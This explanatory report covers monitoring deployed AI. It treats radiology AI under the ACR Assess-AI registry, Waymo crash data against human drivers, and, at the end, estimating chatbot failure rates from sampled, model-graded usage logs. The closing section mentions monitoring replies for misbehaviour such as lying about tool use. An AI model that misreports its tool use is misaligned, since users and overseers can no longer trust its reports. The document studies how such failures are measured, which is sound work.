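Hospitals can check imaging AI more easily than OpenAI can check a chatbot, because a radiologist normally examines the same scan and writes a report. Hospitals can compare the AI's output with that report for every scan, whether or not anyone complains, but few do so systematically. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that the most common method was reviewing old reports by hand. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not check the AI's accuracy against the radiologist's diagnosis.

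On 18 November 2024, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced Assess-AI, a registry to automate the comparison. Hospitals join voluntarily and pay a fee. The Royal College of Radiologists runs a voluntary registry in the UK, but according to Chow and colleagues, it tracks where hospitals use AI and holds no data on performance.

### How the registry compares outputs with reports

ACR asks participating hospitals to send data on all eligible patients, so the registry has a denominator for calculating rates. For each scan, the hospital sends the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's age and sex, and technical details such as the scanner, imaging protocol and software version. A program installed at the hospital replaces patient and physician identifiers with codes that only that hospital can trace back to the individuals.

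In its announcement of the registry's technical framework, ACR (2026) lists twelve findings that Assess-AI supports, including bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, neck fractures and misplaced tubes. Cook, who chairs the college's informatics commission, wrote later in 2026 of "dozens of use cases", so the list has probably grown.

Radiologists write reports in free text, and their style varies between hospitals, so a large language model first has to turn each report into a label. In an example from ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the software adds a question at the end of the report, asking whether the radiologist describes a bleed inside the skull, and tells the model to answer "positive" or "negative". The answer becomes the label, which ACR calls "surrogate ground truth" because a model inferred it and no radiologist checked it. If the imaging AI's result matches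 the label, the registry records agreement. Bone age is a number and breast density is a category, so the registry also needs a rule for how large a difference in either counts as disagreement.

Each month the hospital receives its agreement rate for each AI product and finding, next to the national rate. Stjepanovic (2025) explains in *Assess-AI Report User Guide* that the chart also shows a 95% confidence interval for the national rate. A hospital can fall outside this interval by chance. Suppose the national rate is 94%, from 100,000 scans. The usual interval would run from about 93.85% to 94.15%, because so many scans leave little uncertainty about the average. A hospital that sends 500 scans could easily record anything from 92% to 96%. Even if their AI performed as well as everyone else's, more than nine in ten hospitals of that size would fall outside the national interval. A fair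 comparison has to include the hospital's own sampling error. Repeating the comparison every month also produces the kind of false alarms that the Mynx researchers had to correct for.

The mix of patients also affects the error rate. If a program detects 80% of bleeds and gives a correct negative result on 97% of scans without one, it will be wrong on 3.9% of scans where 5% of patients have a bleed, and on 6.4% where 20% do. A trauma centre would therefore look worse than an outpatient clinic with the same software. ACR also compares hospitals with similar facilities, by region, trauma level and type, which should reduce this problem.

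When agreement falls, staff can look for the cause. In *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, an article for hospital administrators, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) describe a case in which agreement dips after a scanner software upgrade. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would reveal the link. A hospital reviewer can also open each disputed case and see the scan, the report and the AI's output together.

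### Participation and published results

The only participation figure ACR seems to have released comes from an interview with its chief executive, Dana Smetherman, in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. At the time, four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining. Another 22 systems, with 965 facilities, had joined ARCH-AI, ACR's recognition programme for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Coombs and colleagues list contributing to Assess-AI among the criteria for that recognition, but most of the recognised hospitals cannot yet have been sending data, because only four systems were live.

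The interview is undated and the numbers have probably risen since, but the registry started with far lower coverage than the heart registry in the Mynx study, which was nearly complete. Hospitals that volunteer to monitor their AI may also manage it better than other hospitals, so a national rate from Assess-AI may not apply to hospitals outside the registry.

As of early December 2026, ACR's announcements and guides contain no failure rate or real-world agreement rate for any product. Hospitals see their own results and the national benchmark, but not each other's figures. Hospitals that haven't bought the software, regulators and patients can't use any of this to compare products.

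### Why a disagreement may not be an error

When the AI finds no bleed on a scan but the surrogate label is positive, the AI may have missed a bleed, the radiologist may have mistaken a calcium deposit for blood, or the language model may have misread a sentence about an old bleed that has since cleared. The report may also be too vague to show whether there was a bleed, for instance if the radiologist wrote only that nothing had changed since the last scan.

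An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of error the AI makes. About 5% of patients in a typical set of emergency head scans have a bleed. A program that never flagged anything would agree with about 95% of the reports and miss every bleed. Hospitals therefore need separate agreement rates for scans with and without the finding.

### Correcting the disagreement rate

If a hospital knows how often the comparison goes wrong, it can correct for it. It needs two figures. The sensitivity of the comparison is the share of the AI's real errors that appear as disagreements. The false-flag rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that also appear as disagreements. Disagreements come from both groups, so if e is the true error rate:

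observed disagreement = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × false-flag rate

Solving for e gives:

true error rate = (observed disagreement − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the AI and the reports disagree on 6% of scans, the false-flag rate is 3% and the sensitivity is 90%. The true error rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%. For 10,000 scans, the numbers are as follows.

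| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 345 | 9,655 | 10,000 |
| Disagreements | 310 | 290 | 600 |

Only 3% of correct outputs produce a false flag, but correct outputs are so much more common than errors that false flags make up almost half of the disagreements.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the assumed false-flag rate. It would be 5.6% with a false-flag rate of 1% instead of 3%, and 1.2% with a rate of 5%. If the assumed false-flag rate is higher than the observed disagreement rate, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means that at least one input is wrong or that chance had a large effect.

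A hospital cannot get these two figures from the registry's own data. It has to ask radiologists to read a sample of scans afresh, including scans on which the AI and the report agreed, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If 15 of 500 correct outputs had been falsely flagged, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate would run from about 1.7% to 4.9%. The estimated error rate could then range from 1.3% to 4.9%, even if the other two inputs were exact.

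### How accurately language models read the reports

The largest published test used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to monitor Aidoc's bleed-detection program. According to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, the researchers tested the language model on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, then analysed 332,809 head scans. The Aidoc program had flagged 13,569 of these, and the researchers reviewed the images and reports for 200 of the flagged scans. They found only one report in which the language model had missed a bleed. This is encouraging, but the review could not reveal bleeds that the Aidoc program had missed, because the program had flagged all 200 scans.

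Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, gave nine language models the reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. A program from the company Viz.ai had already checked the scans for bleeds. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, including every case where the language models' consensus differed from the program's result and a small sample of the rest. The consensus and the program therefore disagreed on less than 5.8% of all scans.

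For 236 (14%) of the reports they read, the radiologists themselves could not tell whether the author meant that there was a bleed. Flanders and colleagues left these out. On the other 1,490, the best single model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 85% of the bleeds that the reports described and correctly labelled 72% of the reports that described no bleed. Some errors arose because the prompt did not make clear enough that swelling or bruising of the scalp did not count as a bleed.

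Putting these figures straight into the correction formula would be a mistake, because a 28% false-flag rate would give a negative error rate for any product with 6% disagreement. The radiologists chose disputed cases, which are harder than average, so the models would do much better on a random sample. Newer language models may also do better, though no model can extract a clear answer from a report that does not contain one.

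The choice of language model also affected how well the AI appeared to perform. Flanders and colleagues scored the Viz.ai program with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guesswork. For the same program and scans, the score was 0.52 when GPT-4o supplied the labels and 0.57 when the labels came from a vote of all nine models, a statistically significant difference. A registry that switches language models without relabeling older reports could therefore show a change in an AI product's performance when the product has not changed.

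Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 52,719 reports from one year so that they could check a bleed detector across patient groups and types of bleed. They refined the prompt on 400 reports and tested it on another 100. A test of that size can find serious faults, but even a perfect score would not rule out an error rate of up to 3%, which is as high as the false-flag rate in the example above.

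Differences between hospitals may be a smaller problem. *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) tested one prompt on reports from six institutions, covering five categories of finding, and found that it worked consistently. This matters because writing a new prompt for every hospital would be impractical for Assess-AI. ACR acknowledges that language models can invent findings or be overconfident, and it tests its prompts and monitors the results. But its public guidance does not give the sensitivity or false-flag rate for any finding.

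### Errors that the radiologist repeats

Comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report would not reveal an error that both the AI and the radiologist made, even if the report were read perfectly. In Flanders and colleagues' study, radiologists could see the AI's result while dictating their reports, so a negative result may have led some of them to overlook a bleed that the AI had missed.

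The correction formula cannot account for these errors if the hospital has checked its labels only against the reports. Suppose the AI is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans, and radiologists repeat 155 of those errors. The other 345 errors produce 310 disagreements, as in the table, and the remaining 9,655 scans produce 290. Observed disagreement is still 6%, and the formula still gives 3.4%, but the true error rate is 5%. If radiologists came to rely on the AI more, disagreement would fall and the product would seem to improve.

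Weak evidence suggests that readers' agreement with the AI can rise with use. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each of two British hospital trusts to accept or reject AI findings on chest X-rays. Each reader judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. The fitted agreement rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth at one site, but agreement did not change at the other.

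The data do not fully support the abstract's suggestion that this was "evolving automation bias", meaning that readers increasingly deferred to the software. The study had no independent diagnosis for the X-rays, so the readers may have learned, correctly, to trust the AI. Luis and colleagues acknowledge in the paper itself that they cannot tell justified trust from bias. One of the four readers moved towards the AI and another moved away from it, but neither change exceeded the study's limits for chance variation.

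Their system also monitors the AI without labels, by tracking whether the images look unusual and whether the share of positive results changes. This can warn a hospital that something has shifted, but it cannot show how often the AI is wrong. The software kept raw data for only 30 days, so the researchers lost the second site's data before they could analyse them.

Reviewing only the disputed cases misses errors that the AI and the radiologist share. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021, in which radiologists' accuracy at detecting bleeds fell when they used the AI. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers re-examined mainly the scans on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed. A bleed that both had missed would usually have gone unnoticed, so the radiologists'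 true accuracy could have been even lower. The local review tool in Assess-AI has the same weakness if staff open only the disputed cases.

The direct remedy is for radiologists who have not seen the AI's result to re-read a random sample of scans, including those on which the AI and the radiologist's report agreed. A cheaper option is to have other AI models read the same images. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,919 head scans in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, using agreement among several models to estimate how far staff should trust each result. This method does not depend on the radiologist's report, but the models may all miss the same faint bleed, so their agreement does not prove the result is right.

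Shared errors will become harder to measure as AI begins to write the reports. ACR announced in July 2026 that it was working to add report-drafting models to Assess-AI. These models write the first draft of the report that would be used to check them. If a radiologist signs a draft without changes, the draft may have been correct, or the radiologist may not have read it closely.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

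A brain bleed is already on the scan when the AI examines it, so later treatment does not change the right answer. But when a program predicts a future event, staff may treat the patient because of the prediction and prevent the event, which makes a useful prediction look like a false alarm. Ansari and colleagues have pointed out this problem, a form of confounding by treatment.

Suppose a program predicts which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and flags 100. Without extra care, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 15 of the other 900. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 45 of the 60 cases.

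| | Without extra care | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 15 of 900 | 15 of 900 |
| Apparent false alarms | 40 | 85 |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 50% |

The program's predictions are the same in both columns, but the hospital's records show more than twice as many false alarms. More effective treatment makes the program look less accurate. If the developer retrains it on these records, the new version may rate similar patients as low-risk, and staff may stop giving them the care that had kept such patients well.

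The correction formula doesn't help, because the records correctly show that the patients did not deteriorate. The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the warning. It can estimate this by running the program for a time without showing staff the predictions, or by showing warnings for a random selection of patients. The second method gives stronger evidence, but it withholds warnings that might help some patients, which is hard to justify once doctors believe the program works.

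### Who should do the monitoring

In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. It received more than 100, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, and the commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the measuring.

Device makers opposed requiring monitoring for every product. AdvaMed, an industry group, argued that existing quality rules provide for surveillance after approval and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after approval, but that models that keep learning from new data might need it.

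Matching the effort to the risk is reasonable, since an error in a bone-age estimate is rarely as urgent as a missed bleed. The distinction between locked and learning models is less convincing. A locked model can become less accurate when the hospital replaces a scanner, changes a protocol or starts to see different patients, and detecting such changes is one of the main purposes of Assess-AI.

Hospitals and medical groups agreed that the devices should be monitored, but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require monitoring that ranges from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk, and to add AI-specific risks to adverse event reports. It pointed out that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor the devices themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to take responsibility for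 monitoring.

Staffing is probably a bigger obstacle to joining a registry than money. ACR charges $1,500 to $12,500 for Assess-AI, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for hospitals new to its registries. But someone also has to connect the hospital's systems and investigate disagreements. Manufacturers cannot easily do all of this alone, because the hospitals hold the reports and scans. Some radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues said that slow approval for data sharing limited vendors' ability to monitor their products.

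Patients who responded wanted a wider definition of failure. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed extra visits and tests, delays, and distress when an automated result contradicts what people know about their own bodies. Assess-AI would record none of these, because it measures whether the AI's output agrees with the radiology report and does not follow the patient afterwards.

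Monitoring would matter even more if it replaced premarket evidence. ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes a petition in which an AI company asks the FDA to exempt some software from premarket clearance. In return, companies would commit to a monitoring plan that the agency could audit. ACR expects radiologists to do much of the work and sees a role for its registry, so it has an interest in the outcome. Under such a system, an uncorrected agreement rate could become the main evidence that a product works.

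ACR is also giving hospitals a reason to monitor their AI. On 1 December 2026 it announced an accreditation programme that will assess continuous monitoring, among other things, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The programme puts more of the responsibility for monitoring on hospitals, although the hospital association had asked for manufacturers to take it on.

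In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices over time in the hospitals that use them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. He also doubted that having a clinician look at every image offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. Such checks would also help to estimate the shared errors that Assess-AI cannot detect.

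ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Clinicians can use the network to report incidents that an agreement rate would not reveal, such as a result that reached the wrong doctor. But as with MAUDE, the fraction of incidents that get reported is unknown.

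## Driverless cars: compulsory crash reports and miles driven

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, the road safety agency that also receives Waymo's recall filings, and NHTSA publishes the reports. Hospitals, by contrast, choose whether to join Assess-AI, and outsiders cannot see their results. A crash is also harder to miss than a bleed on a scan, because the company usually operates the car and the car's sensors record the impact. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

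### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which now applies to 106 named companies. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

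NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days from learning of a crash to report it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. They must report even alleged crashes they have not verified, and can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late or false report.

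Before June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. Several companies might have to report the same crash, and a company with no crashes still had to file a monthly report. The 2025 amendment ended these requirements, so a fall in reports after that date may result from the new rules rather than safer cars. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, welcomed the decision to keep the reporting order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

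In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of data collection under the same rules. The agency expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year and plans to turn the order into a regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

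### Crash reports without miles

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more vehicles that cover many more miles.

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the crash-reporting order. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can request mileage when it investigates. It also objects to the extra burden, but this seems small. If each of the 67 companies expected to report automated-driving crashes spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, the same time NHTSA allows for a crash report, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year, compared with the 19,208 hours a year the agency already expects companies to spend on the order.

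Knowing the miles driven would not be enough to compare the crash rates of driver-assistance systems, because the share of crashes that get reported also differs between systems. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the federal reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund. They used data from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies still had to report slight contact, and discarded most of the records.

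| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Records of automated vehicle crashes | | 1,692 |
| Duplicates and updates | 715 | 977 |
| Off public roads, not a crash, or automation off | 239 | 738 |
| No usable description | 2 | 736 |
| Too minor for a reasonable person to tell the police | 577 | 159 |
| Other companies' vehicles | 70 | 89 |
| Waymo vehicles with a human supervisor on board | 25 | 64 |

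Many duplicates arose because two companies reported the same crash, as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, did. After removing duplicates, Teoh and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the remaining incidents for other reasons, such as a human driving or a parking gate arm hitting the car. They removed duplicates and very minor crashes in separate, larger cuts, although Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* includes both in this quarter.

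The three researchers read Waymo's description of each crash to decide which were too minor to count. They asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag opened, and usually excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They kept the 79 crashes rated "maybe", which makes the result less favourable to Waymo.

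### Matching Waymo to human drivers

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in this period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues combined police records from Arizona, California and Texas with federal estimates of miles driven in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The human total was 900,509 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million.

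An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two cars counts as two involvements. Waymo explains that its own rate divides the number of Waymo cars in crashes by the miles its fleet drove, so the human rate must also be based on vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US drivers had 3.3 involvements per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles. Using the crash rate for human drivers would make a driverless fleet look about 1.7 times as bad, relative to them, as it is.

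| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The overall human rate depends on how people's miles are split among the cities, and Waymo's miles are split differently. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the result only slightly, to about 67% fewer crashes. The Austin estimate is very uncertain because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Based on its two crashes, Waymo's true rate in Austin could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

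The decision about which crashes were too minor to count has a far larger effect. With the minor crashes included, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. If only the 25 definite cases counted, the rate would be 88% below it. Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes at the human rate, so it would match that rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor. That many errors seems unlikely, since the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed across all companies.

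Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo drives more on slow streets, but Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for it because nobody publishes miles by speed limit for both groups.

### Correcting for crashes that people do not report

People often settle small crashes privately, partly to protect their insurance premiums, whereas a driverless car company risks a penalty if it leaves one out. Police records therefore understate the human crash rate and make driverless cars look worse by comparison. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by removing Waymo crashes that people would not have reported. Waymo's researchers instead raise the human count:

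corrected human rate = police-reported rate ÷ share of crashes reported

The correction for unreported crashes comes from Blincoe and colleagues (2023), who estimated for NHTSA that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Since police records would then contain only 68% of injury crashes, the human rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. In Waymo's latest data, the corrected human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67, or 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

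The 32% is a national estimate, and the share may differ between cities. Waymo's rate would still be 76% to 87% lower if the share were anywhere from 10% to 50%. Teoh and colleagues point out that the method also assumes people's unreported crashes are similar to the minor ones that driverless car companies report. Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no suitable estimate of how many there are. If people fail to report some of them, Waymo's advantage on these measures is larger than it appears.

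### Waymo's own analyses

Waymo's peer-reviewed study (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and compares 11 types of crash. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, the largest reduction of any type. An earlier Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so the estimated reduction depends on which crashes are counted. In June 2025 the company refocused its public data page on the most severe outcomes, but the figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded (Waymo, 2025).

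Waymo's later releases are its data at 170 million miles, its data at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and its current data page, which runs to the end of June 2026.

| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag opened | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

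Each release includes the miles from the one before, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. It weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its cars drive there, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. The effect is very large in San Francisco. Dividing the human injury rates from the IIHS study by 0.68 gives 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

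Most of this gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busiest streets. The IIHS figure may also be too low, because many Californian crash records lacked coordinates and the researchers had to match them by place name. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, but more than half of the injury crashes it expects from human drivers are in San Francisco. If Waymo used the IIHS figure of 1.87 instead of its own 6.71, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

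### Comparing crash types without mileage

Researchers can learn something about companies that publish no mileage by comparing the types of crash their vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers 2,450 incidents, drawn from every company that filed reports on automated driving systems (ADS). A language model classified each incident by crash type from its description, and Jang compared the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

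Two differences between driverless cars and human drivers persisted however Jang defined a police-reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, at 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 19% to 56% of the human share. These are shares of all crashes, so they could be lower because driverless cars have these crashes less often or because they have other types more often. The finding on turning crashes is less certain, because the federal data have no field for checking how well the model identified these crashes.

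Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which takes the vehicles that others hit as a sample of the traffic on the road. In a rear-end crash between two cars, the car behind strikes and the car in front is struck. If every car is equally likely to be struck per mile, the number of times a fleet's cars are struck indicates how much they drive. Dividing the number of times they strike another car by this number gives:

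(exposure × striking rate) ÷ (exposure × struck rate) = striking rate ÷ struck rate

For human drivers, the ratio of striking another vehicle to being struck is 1, because each crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Without Waymo, the largest operator in the data, the ratio was 0.14, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.45.

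Miles driven cancel out of the ratio, as exposure does when analysts compare the mix of adverse event reports, so the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crash per mile. If a fleet had ten times as many crashes of both kinds per mile, its ratio would be the same.

The assumption that all cars are equally likely to be struck could also be wrong. If driverless cars brake abruptly and this doubles how often others hit them from behind, their ratio of striking to struck crashes halves even if they strike others as often as before. The IIHS study includes mileage, so it can be used to check the method. Waymo's cars struck another car from behind twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, which would suggest 85% fewer striking crashes than for human drivers. The direct comparison per mile gives 91% fewer. The two figures differ because Waymo's cars were also struck 40% less often than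 people's, though chance could explain that. In this case the method slightly understated Waymo's advantage, but two striking crashes are too few to be conclusive.

### How strong the evidence is

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and its own researchers wrote its peer-reviewed studies. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage. That mileage would have to be about three times the true figure for Waymo's crash rate to equal the human one.

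The companies also write the crash descriptions on which the IIHS researchers based their judgements. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions alone. The descriptions often omitted facts that appeared elsewhere in the crash reports, such as a police investigation. Jang therefore used the recorded contact areas for the rear-end ratio.

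Towing data can also mislead, because companies collect a driverless car that cannot resume driving by itself even if the damage is slight. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Counting every tow as a sign of severity would therefore exaggerate how bad these crashes were.

**Severe crashes.** The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is 85% below the human figure. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

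Deaths are rarer still. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but it could have only three by chance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and for now it includes deaths in the serious-injury category.

**Empty cars.** About half of the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. Both points are fair, but empty trips also add to the miles used to calculate the crash rate. If Waymo's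 cars were also empty for about half of their miles, Waymo would have had about 2.5 police-reportable crashes for every million miles with a passenger, 39% below the human rate per mile.

**New cities and roads.** Teoh and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to places that Waymo enters later. In Atlanta, a recent example, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, so a count of zero is weak evidence. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a separate estimate, and none of its current cities gets much snow.

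**Software changes.** Waymo pools all its driverless miles, although it updates the software repeatedly and has recalled some versions. It says that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Both points are true, but a pooled rate can hide a bad release. At the pace Waymo gave with its 170-million-mile release, its cars drive 5 million miles in little more than a week. If one version tripled the injury rate over that distance, it would add about seven crashes to the existing 182, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

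Waymo says it relies on other tests to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The crash rate can confirm that the fleet as a whole has done well, but it would be slow to reveal a dangerous update.

### Companies that publish no comparable mileage

After excluding minor crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of these companies. In 2023, Cruise had 38 such crashes without a driver on board and Waymo had 16. Cruise would have needed to drive about 22 million driverless miles that year to match Waymo's rate. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and the federal data do not include how many miles it drove that year, so it is still unknown whether its rate was higher than Waymo's.

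Tesla also reports crashes of its automated driving system. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new reports, one of which the company classified as a collision under a remote operator. But according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Since 2014, California has also required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes to the state. These reports can be used to check how many crashes news-based databases miss, but comparing companies' crash rates also requires their mileage.

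IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. It also wants standard codes for injuries and damage, because reading thousands of descriptions will become impractical as fleets grow. Waymo told Axios that it supports the recommendations for fuller reporting. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress.

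## Chatbots: failure rates from the developer's own usage logs

Like Waymo, a company that hosts a chatbot can record all use of its product, because every message and reply passes through its servers. These logs resemble a registry, and they include bad replies that nobody complained about. But a chatbot log ends with the last message, so it doesn't show what happens to the user afterwards, while a joint registry can link a hip implant to another operation ten years later. The logs also leave out the use of any copies of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

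### From logs to a rate

A developer cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, so it takes a random sample, has a language model label each conversation, and has people check some of the labels. It then uses the share of failures in the sample to estimate the share across all conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version of this method. The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. They kept the grading instructions fixed and reported failures per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply.

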